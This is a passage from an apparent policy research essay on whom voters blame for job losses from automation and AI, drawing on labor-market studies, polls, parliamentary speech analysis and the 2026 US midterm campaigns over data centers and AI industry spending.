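Chaudoin and Mangini argue that ignorance may not fully explain reactions to automation, since participants reacted differently to different causes of layoffs after reading about them. That is a fair point, but we can't infer from it how many people know the cause of a layoff when no researcher has explained it.

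### The case that voters make no mistake

Suppose a machinist knows that a robot replaced her. No candidate offers to remove the robot, and she might not want that anyway, since her old plant could then lose business to more automated competitors. But one candidate offers a tariff on imported cars. If it works, American plants will sell more cars and may hire more people, perhaps including her. She can vote for the tariff while still knowing that a robot took her job.

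*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) found experimentally that telling people about job losses from technology made Republicans more likely to demand tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs. Both groups remained reluctant to restrict the technology itself. Respondents in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment reacted similarly, though they could not ask for limits on machines.

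Wu interprets her result as people blaming and penalizing groups they already consider unwelcome. The participants may instead have chosen whatever they thought would protect the remaining jobs. The split between the parties makes this harder to believe, because the most effective remedy for automation shouldn't depend on whom someone votes for. Republicans and Democrats may sincerely disagree about what works, but much of that disagreement probably comes from their parties.

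A lack of options can't be the whole explanation either. Chaudoin and Mangini let participants support limits on automation, but tariffs on cars still received almost a third of total support when American technology had caused the layoffs. However, participants could support all three policies at once, so they never had to choose between the tariff and the limit.

The machinist might also be wrong about the remedy. Chugunova and colleagues point out that firms can cut labor costs either by buying abroad or by automating, so trade barriers may lead them to automate more. She could then lose her next job too because of the tariff. Plenty of people who know exactly why a plant closed could make this mistake about economic policy.

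The best way to find out whether people blame foreigners by mistake or by choice is to tell them what caused the job losses, and experiments that did this had mixed results. Telling Ladreit's readers that machines were the cause made almost no difference, but Di Tella and Rodrik's readers wanted much more trade protection when told that trade was the cause. Some people may want tariffs whatever the cause, and others only when the cause is trade.

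This defense applies to the machinist's vote, but not to everything she might say about foreigners. If she tells her neighbors that Mexican workers took her job, she is wrong, even if her reasons for wanting a tariff are sensible.

### When the machine has a famous maker at home

Few people could name the company that made the robot in their local plant, but a handful of well-known companies, many of them American, make the leading AI systems, and their chief executives are often in the news. None of the experiments on layoffs was designed to study blame when the technology's makers are well known, so what follows is inference.

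If people blame foreigners because foreigners are easy to picture, AI companies should attract more blame than robots did. If people need an outsider to blame, Americans may still prefer to blame immigrants or Chinese AI companies, unless they come to see technology executives as a hostile group too. A general liking for technology would protect AI companies only while people like AI and feel safe in their jobs.

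If politicians and the press tell voters whom to blame, much depends on whether they name the companies. They could propose a tax or a ban, which would be as easy to describe as a tariff. The GM experiment also suggests how a company might avoid blame. People blamed GM most often before they read any explanation, and most of the explanations reduced its share of the blame. An AI company, or an employer that replaces staff with AI, could likewise point to competition or government policy.

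Chaudoin and Mangini's model implies that American nationalists will prefer compensation to restriction as long as American companies lead in AI. If Chinese systems began to replace American workers, the same voters should become more willing to restrict AI, and Chaudoin and Mangini expect this could extend to American systems. Their story about Cisco named a well-known American maker, but they asked people about remedies, not blame, and someone who wants higher unemployment benefits may still blame Cisco.

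If voters have been choosing tariffs for lack of a better option, they should switch when a candidate offers to limit AI directly. A tariff on cars might help a machinist, but it does little for a paralegal whose firm now uses software to review documents.

Comparing countries could help separate some of these explanations. Nationalists in a country that buys its AI from abroad have no leading industry to protect, so they should be more willing to restrict the technology than nationalists in the United States. If their views depend instead on a general liking for technology, it should make little difference where the companies are based.

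## Whom do voters blame for job loss from AI?

Robots were barely an issue in the 2016 election, but by 2026 AI was constantly in the news and several large companies had cited it as a reason for layoffs. That makes AI easy to blame. Whether the blame is fair depends on how many jobs AI has eliminated. So far, economists have found little sign of mass layoffs but a marked drop in the hiring of young people for work that AI can do.

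### What AI has done to jobs so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the Eloundou score described earlier. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. These figures may somewhat overstate growth, because the sample includes only firms that appear in the data throughout, and those firms tend to grow faster than others.

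Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If it had grown as fast in the exposed occupations as in the rest, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 at the start. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%. With data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people losing or leaving jobs. It is largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

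Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this pattern without claiming that AI caused it. Interest rates also rose in this period. Dobson (2026) reported on research suggesting that working from home makes employers less inclined to hire young people. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation "flawed" in response to an earlier version of the payroll study.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work and interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. It also shrinks when the researchers control for education, which could mean that the market for graduates weakened for other reasons. But AI is good at the sort of knowledge that people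 learn from textbooks, so controlling for education might also hide some of AI's effect. AI plausibly caused part of the gap, but how large a part is unknown.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. But fewer contracts ended, too, and firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. If an office of 100 people used to lose ten a year and hire ten, and now loses six and hires six, it still has 100 people, but four fewer young applicants are hired each year. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, a figure readers could easily mistake for 75,000 lost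 jobs.

Canadian researchers are more doubtful that AI is responsible. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was behind a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette found that employment had generally grown through 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population change or trade tensions with the United States. But the Bank of Canada found signs that getting hired had become harder in exposed occupations. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The two groups lost or left their jobs at virtually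 the same rate.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compares how vacancies and layoffs among American workers of all ages changed in more and less exposed occupations as generative AI spread. Vacancies fell and moves into unemployment rose in the more exposed occupations relative to the others, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the margins of error were small enough to rule out mass displacement. This is compatible with the payroll study, since a drop in hiring among people in their early twenties could easily disappear in an average for all ages.

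None of these studies estimates the total number of jobs lost to AI, as others have for robots and imports. If AI has done harm so far, it has mostly been through jobs that firms never offered, which is not strictly displacement because nobody loses a job. This also makes blame difficult to assign, because a graduate who applies for 200 jobs and gets none cannot know whether firms would have offered more jobs without AI.

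### How many people think AI took a job

In a Generation Lab poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in the summer of 2026, 27% said they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios' *Youth poll*, which reported the result, noted that research suggests a smaller share of job losses. Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, said of AI that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

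The 27% includes people who only know someone who lost a job to AI, so it can be much higher than the share of jobs lost. Suppose everyone knows what has happened to the jobs of 20 other people. If 1.5% of people had lost a job to AI, and these losses were spread evenly, about 27% could truthfully say that they or someone they knew had lost one. So the poll does not prove that young people are exaggerating. But 1.5% of American workers would be more than two million people, which is hard to reconcile with layoff data that show no clear rise.

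People who have been laid off rarely mention AI. When Gallup asked them to describe the main reason they lost their jobs, 1% gave a reason related to AI or automation, according to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. Another 15% mentioned restructuring or downsizing, and 3% said their employer had eliminated their role. In the first quarter of 2026, about 21% of employees said their company had laid people off, but they did not generally see AI as the reason.

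Part of the difference between 27% and 1% must come from the questions. Generation Lab mentioned AI and asked about anyone the respondent knew, while Gallup let people explain their own layoffs in their own words. A March 2026 poll suggests that mentioning AI brings it to mind as a threat. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 56% of voters were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, while 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job.

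Laid-off workers can also be wrong about why they lost their jobs. A manager may describe a cut as restructuring when software now does the work, and Fox Business cautions that AI may have contributed to some of these cuts. Gallup's result is still strong evidence that most displaced workers don't yet blame AI. The belief that AI is taking jobs seems more common among people judging what happened to others.

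### Fear of what comes next

Americans expect far more job losses from AI than they have seen. In a survey that Hartley and colleagues ran in March 2026, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. In 2024, workers told the New York Fed that they had a 13% chance of losing their job within a year for any reason, which works out to about 24% over two years. Together, the two surveys would mean that workers attribute most of their risk of job loss to AI. Answers to the 2026 survey varied widely, though, and more than half of the workers who didn't use AI at work put their risk below 5%.

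It is too early to say whether these fears will prove correct, although Hartley and colleagues say they are "not borne out" by the data on layoffs and vacancies. A bookkeeper who said in March 2026 that she had a one-in-five chance of losing her job by March 2028 could not have been proved wrong by July 2026, and AI systems have kept improving. She would be misplacing blame only if she lost the job for another reason and blamed AI.

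The survey also found that, among workers in similar occupations, those who used AI for ten more hours a week put their risk of losing their job to it 3.2 points higher. The more worried users were more likely to use AI for tasks such as programming and mathematics, while the less worried were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do central parts of their own work. If so, these workers can learn that AI threatens their jobs without hearing it from a politician, whereas few factory workers could have tried out a robot or a Chinese supplier for themselves. But a higher risk of replacement may also lead to heavier use, if employers push AI hardest on the people they hope to replace.

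The wider public is pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs but not on economic growth. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported on an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by the research firm CivicScience. Positive views on whether AI would speed up economic growth exceeded negative ones by 10 points, but negative views on whether it would create more jobs led by 30 points. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. The French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) cites a survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

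People can expect job losses without thinking anyone has done wrong. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters to answer in their own words, and people of all ages and both parties compared AI to earlier technologies. A Democrat in her late thirties or forties said that AI was no different from the Industrial Revolution and that people should always be learning new skills. Someone with that view may see job losses as a normal part of progress.

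### Who should pay and who is to blame

None of these figures comes from a question that asked people to choose among AI companies, employers, the government, immigrants and offshoring, so they do not show whom voters hold responsible. The nearest evidence is on who should pay. These are Blue Rose Research's results from March 2026, by how people voted in 2024:

| View | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
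|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tech companies' AI profits and hold them financially responsible for American jobs AI eliminates | 55% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| Let tech companies profit as much as the free market allows | 24% | 18% | 24% | 30% |
| Not sure | 21% | 18% | 21% | 24% |

The question combines two ideas, since someone could want companies to pay for lost jobs without wanting to limit their profits. It also leaves out employers that aren't tech companies, such as a bank whose managers decide to replace its clerks with software. And people may want AI companies to pay simply because those companies can afford it.

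On a second question, about how to fund help for displaced workers, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27% preferred a tax on fortunes above $50 million. If voters only wanted someone rich to pay, the two taxes should have been about equally popular. Trump voters preferred the AI tax by 50% to 20%, though many of them may dislike wealth taxes in general. The results fit the idea that people think AI companies owe something for the jobs AI eliminates. Blue Rose also tests which political messages raise support for Democrats, and a poll with less pointed wording might have found weaker support for making companies pay.

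Many voters also think the government should protect them. In the same survey, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults in an October AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce. If layoffs rise, these voters could morally blame the government for neglecting workers without believing that it caused the layoffs.

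### AI washing

A company that cuts jobs because it hired too many people or its sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Critics call this AI washing. People who believe the company attribute too many job losses to AI, and they may also blame managers less, as the GM experiment suggests.

DG Trésor notes that the first waves of layoffs attributed to AI were mostly in exposed sectors such as finance and computing, as one would expect if AI had caused them. But it adds that firms sometimes use AI as a pretext for layoffs they make for other reasons. American data also give some reason to suspect this. Hartley and colleagues name seven big companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, that have cited AI as a reason for major job cuts since 2025, yet layoffs in exposed occupations did not rise significantly. This does not show that any of these companies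 misled anyone, because real replacement at a few large firms could be too small to detect in national data, and other firms may have hired similar workers at the same time.

Some people suspect instead that employers understate AI's role. A firm worried about angry staff or customers has good reason to talk about restructuring rather than AI. Company statements can therefore be a poor guide. Microsoft is on Hartley and colleagues' list, but Fox Business reported that when the company cut 4,800 positions, it insisted that AI was not replacing those jobs. Both statements could be true of different layoffs, but an outsider can't easily check either.

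A company can also be sincere but mistaken about what AI can do. Suppose an insurer cuts a fifth of its claims staff because it expects AI to handle their cases, and the software turns out not to be good enough. Managers would not have made the cut if not for AI, but AI did not replace anyone. To classify such a case, a researcher would need to know whether software took over the work, the remaining staff absorbed it, a contractor abroad picked it up or nobody did it. Layoff announcements seldom include this information.

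AI washing and under-reporting can happen at the same time. Companies announce layoffs and may attribute too many of them to AI, but they have no reason to announce that they have stopped advertising junior jobs. The public could then overestimate AI's part in layoffs and underestimate its part in the decline of entry-level hiring. This possibility fits the research, in which signs of change are clearer in hiring than in layoffs. A young person who mistakenly says that an employer replaced a friend with AI may still be right to suspect that AI has made work harder to find.

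### Blaming foreign workers for what AI did

An American programmer might blame AI for losing her job when her firm has moved the work to India. If software now does the work, she might still blame programmers in India. She might also blame colleagues on temporary work visas. The older habit of blaming foreigners could therefore persist even in the industry that makes AI.

In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline among young workers in exposed occupations broadly remained when they considered the effects of outsourcing. A graduate who blames only offshoring for the shortage of entry-level software jobs is therefore probably missing part of the cause. But the finding is an average over many firms, some of which may well have sent work abroad, and it does not show whether companies hired visa workers in place of Americans.

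Few Americans put immigration or tariffs first when pollsters ask how to help workers. In the *2025 American Worker Survey Topline* from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization, 6% of respondents most wanted elected officials to reduce unauthorized immigration and 3% to raise tariffs. The cost of everyday essentials came first, with 41%. AI was not among the options, so the survey can't show whether people would have put it ahead of immigration.

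An earlier survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, conducted years before ChatGPT, did offer that choice. Axios' *Americans say AI poses greater job threat than immigration* reported that 58% considered AI the greater threat to American jobs over the next ten years, while 42% chose immigration and offshoring. Yet in the 2016 election survey that Wu used, almost nobody mentioned automation when asked an open question about the country's most important problem. The two questions are very different, but together the answers suggest that many people will agree that machines threaten jobs when asked, even if they rarely raise the subject themselves.

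### AI compared with offshoring

The best evidence on how people compare AI with foreign competition comes from an experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked participants to judge scenarios whose features varied at random, a method called conjoint design. One scenario might combine AI with lower prices and many lost jobs, and another might combine offshoring with the same prices and fewer lost jobs. From thousands of such judgments, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters by itself.

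Participants, especially American Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. Support among Republicans and Canadians varied more. Participants in the earlier layoff experiments also reacted less strongly to machines than to offshoring. This evidence suggests that the fame of AI companies has not made AI less acceptable than foreign labor. But Democrats who prefer AI to offshoring may still want AI companies to pay for the jobs AI eliminates. Most Harris voters in the Blue Rose survey wanted them to.

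The experiment also found that people cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. This may be its most important result for the politics of AI, because many Americans rank living costs as their top concern. Voters might forgive many job losses if AI made groceries or insurance noticeably cheaper, but the same losses could provoke much more anger if firms kept the savings as profit. This is inferred from people's reactions to hypothetical scenarios, and real price cuts are harder to notice than ones described in a survey. Robots and imports have also lowered prices, but people do not seem to give either much credit for it.

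For an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Borwein and colleagues also asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would assist workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar combinations of answers. If people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect higher prices and worse products, for instance, the method may group them together. It doesn't use age, income or other personal characteristics to form the groups.

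*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes four groups that researchers found. The most optimistic people expect AI to assist workers and bring customers lower prices and better products. The most threatened expect it to harm consumers and think companies will replace people simply to save money. That last belief is closer to blame than most poll results are, because it attributes a selfish motive to employers. It may be correct, since firms often do replace workers to cut costs.

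People's beliefs about AI predicted which policies they wanted from the government. Those who felt threatened tended to favor policies that would delay or stop job losses, including heavy regulation or bans on some systems. The optimists preferred to help workers adapt through education, retraining or financial support. Two voters could therefore agree that AI caused a layoff and still want different policies, because one expects AI to benefit most people and the other does not. However, the survey can't show that the beliefs came first, since someone who already favors regulating business may be quicker to believe that AI will do harm.

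The groups also aligned with existing party preferences, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit the divisions. Politicians still have plenty of opportunity to do so. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, concern about the speed of AI development was bipartisan, and few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

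## What do parties and candidates do with the anger?

A graduate who can't find a first job may be angry without knowing whom to blame. Politicians can use that anger only if they give her someone to blame and something to vote for. Trump did this for factory workers in 2016 by blaming foreign trade and promising tariffs. In the American elections of November 2026, many candidates campaigned against the AI industry, but they talked mainly about electricity bills and corruption, not jobs.

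### What members of parliament say about AI and work

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched in many languages for words related to AI and automation and found 19,411 matching speeches. A large language model, which was not shown the speaker's party, classified 5,317 of these as connecting the technology to work. For each of those, it recorded whether the speaker treated AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker favored.

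A human coder read 538 of the speeches to check the model. The model's labels for whether a speech was about AI and work matched the coder's 97.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 85.8% on another 190 speeches chosen largely because they were hard to classify. The model was a little less reliable at identifying responses, scoring 0.88 on the main set and 0.83 on the hard one, where 1 is a perfect match.

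| Response | Examples | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, a national AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, a say for workers, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

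The speeches rarely mention compensation, which is surprising because researchers have generally expected new technology to create demand for it. Coding errors can't explain this, because the model found only about 125 mentions, and if it had missed as many again, the share would still be under 5%. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have lost out to AI so far to form a group that parties want to win over.

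The figure for restriction overstates how keen politicians are to protect jobs. Chueri and Törnberg sorted the restrictive responses by topic, and the largest group, at 36.1%, concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of restrictive responses, or about 6% of all responses. The sorting was exploratory, and a copyright rule may also protect an illustrator's income, but few of these speakers proposed stopping a bank from replacing its clerks.

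AI and work also remain a minor subject in parliament. They came up in about 2 of every 1,000 speeches in 2023 and about 6 of every 1,000 in early 2026.

Parties differ much more in what they say about AI than in how often they mention it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, and the radical left most often favored restricting it. Greens also tended to see AI as a threat but were evenly split between restricting and enabling it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often and, on balance, favored enabling AI.

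The radical right gained votes from people exposed to robots, but its speakers talk about AI much like conservatives and liberals do. All these parties described AI as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of speeches that took a clear view, and as a threat in about a third. Chueri and Törnberg think that AI fits easily into the radical right's usual talk of national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, while workplace rules do not.

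A bookkeeper who worries about software will therefore hear little about it from these parties, and probably a good deal about immigration. That could encourage misplaced blame, but the study can't show that it does, because its 5,317 speeches would not include one that blamed immigrants for unemployment without mentioning AI.

The study covers lower houses, so it leaves out the United States Senate, where some of AI's best-known American critics sit. It also ends before the 2026 campaign. Governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties, so a party's position may change when it wins or loses office.

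### Does a promise to protect workers win support?

Parties may also avoid the subject because they expect it to win them few votes. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) studied how voters respond to candidates who offer to protect workers from economic change. Job losses from automation and AI did not drive support for these candidates the way offshoring did. Baccini and colleagues found a similar contrast in support for radical leaders.

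If so, a candidate who promises to save jobs gains more by blaming foreign rivals than by blaming machines, even if she knows that machines caused most of the job losses.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political speeches about AI can mobilize people, using a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. When offered three petitions on Change.org, 45% said they would sign one.

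The other participants first read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. The table gives the change from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
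|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to an angry campaign speech, made people want more government action but did not change their willingness to sign.

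About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they got a link at the end of the survey. Two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that the statements no longer affected their policy views.

The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had held the opposite opinion. For example, the pessimistic one made optimists more worried about jobs but had less effect on people who were already worried. A message like that does little to help a party mobilize its supporters. Battiston and colleagues think this and uncertainty about who will win and lose from AI help explain why parties had avoided the issue.

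### American politicians who name a culprit

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has blamed "Big Tech oligarchs" for the threat to jobs and called for a shorter working week and a tax on robots. In October 2025, he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, more than half the country's total. His staff produced that figure with the help of ChatGPT, so it is closer to a guess than a forecast. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers until the country has strong regulations.

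Few Democrats had gone as far by the summer. The New Republic reported on a June poll of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group. It found that 73% were concerned that AI would cause job losses, and at least 80% wanted the government to support retraining for people who lose their jobs to it. The group's spokesman, Ravi Mangla, complained that neither party was responding. The group favors policies like retraining, and some of its questions invited agreement, but other pollsters have found similar worry about jobs.

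Some Republicans have also taken up the issue. In November 2025, Senator Josh Hawley joined a Democrat, Mark Warner, in proposing that large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, predicted in 2025 that job losses from AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

Trump presents AI as a source of jobs. In PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, he says he would want a data center in his town because "the jobs are enormous". According to the same report, data centers create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's supporters claim.

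The two parties in Congress don't yet differ much on AI and jobs. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member's record on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The party averages were close on jobs and the economy, as they were on safety, regulation and national security. The only large gap was on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

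### Data centers in the 2026 midterms

The campaign followed that division. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of them had attacked data centers and large technology companies. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the industry, reported in *The AI Election* (2026) that campaign ads made such attacks in 136 races for Congress and governor. The ads came from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. Between 2020 and 2024, the group counted only two ads from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech.

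The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, told voters that data centers were raising their bills. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "surveillance" but not for words about jobs, so it may have missed ads about AI and unemployment. Still, an Axios analysis of candidates' ads, quoted in Political Wire's *2026 Midterm Ads Offer Clues to 2028 Strategies* (2026), found that the Democrats built their victory largely on affordability and health care.

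Data centers are easier to campaign against than the robots in Kroger's Ohio warehouse were. They are large and easy to film, and voters who worry about the cost of electricity get a bill every month. A mayor or governor can also promise to refuse the next data center. Data centers often belong to outsiders, too. In an ad against Senator Jon Husted, the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". Brown was blaming the kind of outsiders that Baccini and colleagues think automation lacks, though for taking public money rather than jobs.

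Fear for jobs may still have contributed to the hostility. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on a discussion among political professionals a week after the election. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, had heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. If he is right, some people afraid for their jobs voted against a data center, much as some people in declining British towns may have voted against immigration. None of the election polls tested this.

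### How much did AI matter to voters?

The polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In Buchanan's post-election survey, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Five months earlier, Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) also found that 1% of voters named AI as their most important issue, while 29% named the cost of living. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the network's exit polls called data centers a major factor.

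These results are compatible. A voter may name prices as her top issue and still call data centers a major factor, because she counts them among the reasons her electricity is expensive. Buchanan's respondents also placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on.

It is harder to say whether AI changed who won. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, according to CBS News, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. Newsweek points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records as AI boosters. But Republicans were losing nationwide for other reasons, and Newsweek doesn't compare the boosters with AI skeptics in equally competitive seats, which is the comparison needed to judge whether their AI records mattered.

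The Democratic group Tomorrow Together tried to measure the effect of AI more directly. According to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026), it was spending $4 million on ads against four House Republicans who had voted in 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Two of the four, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, lost. But the ads came only days before the election, and the swing against Republicans could have defeated both men anyway.

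Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said Republican campaigns had missed voters' concerns about jobs, the economy and AI, according to EconoTimes' *DeSantis Says GOP Campaigns Missed Voters’ Economic and AI Concerns* (2026).

### The AI industry's own campaign money

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the election through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

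Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted light regulation. In November, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina, and she also lost.

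Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. However, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But most of that money, about $170 million, came from the cryptocurrency industry, including the $64 million it spent trying to keep Brown out of the Senate.

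The spending did give Democrats an easy target. In North Carolina, one ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. If voters come to blame AI companies for lost jobs, the companies' political spending will make it harder for them to present themselves as bystanders.

### Can AI mobilize voters now?

Battiston and colleagues ran their survey two years before these elections, when hardly any party was talking about AI. Since then, opponents of data centers have won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and more than a hundred campaigns have paid for ads against the technology industry. Campaigns usually test a message before they spend money on it, so many of them must have found that this one worked. We can no longer assume that politicians can't mobilize people against AI.

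The narrower finding, that warnings about jobs don't move people to act, may well still hold. The candidates who attacked the industry in 2026 mostly chose other complaints, perhaps because they had found that promises to protect workers from AI win few votes. They may instead have avoided the issue of jobs because few voters had yet seen AI take one. Only a new experiment could tell these explanations apart.

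A rise in layoffs could change the politics quickly. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible displacement could strengthen demands for compensation, sharpen the left's opposition to AI or give the radical right an opening. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He argues that people who lose their livelihoods to AI will not accept higher productivity as a consolation.

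Candidates would then need a remedy for lost jobs, and a ban on data centers is at best an indirect one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would end the careers they were just starting. When the moderator at the post-election discussion asked what policymakers could do for them, Mamo said he didn't think there was a robust set of answers yet. He suggested training and perhaps rules on layoffs caused by AI, but admitted that such rules would be hard to enforce because someone would first have to show that AI caused the layoffs.

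## How could misplaced blame distort AI regulation?

Candidates who want to respond to anger over lost jobs need a policy that voters will recognize as a response, whether or not it helps anyone who lost a job. The best-documented case is the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which President Trump imposed partly to bring back factory work. Enough time has passed for economists to compare the changes in employment and voting that followed.

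### Tariffs that won votes but not jobs

During the trade war, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21%. China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8% to 21.8%, and the American government paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) followed 722 commuting zones through these years. For each zone, they measured how much the new American tariffs protected local industries, how much foreign tariffs hurt those industries, and how much farm aid it received.

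The protected zones gained almost no jobs. Through the end of 2023, American tariffs raised the share of people in work by an estimated 0.07 percentage points in the average zone, or about 70 people in 100,000. The margin of error runs from a small loss to a gain of about 0.2 points. Manufacturing, which the tariffs were supposed to revive, showed no gain. Foreign retaliation cost jobs in the first two years, but that effect faded.

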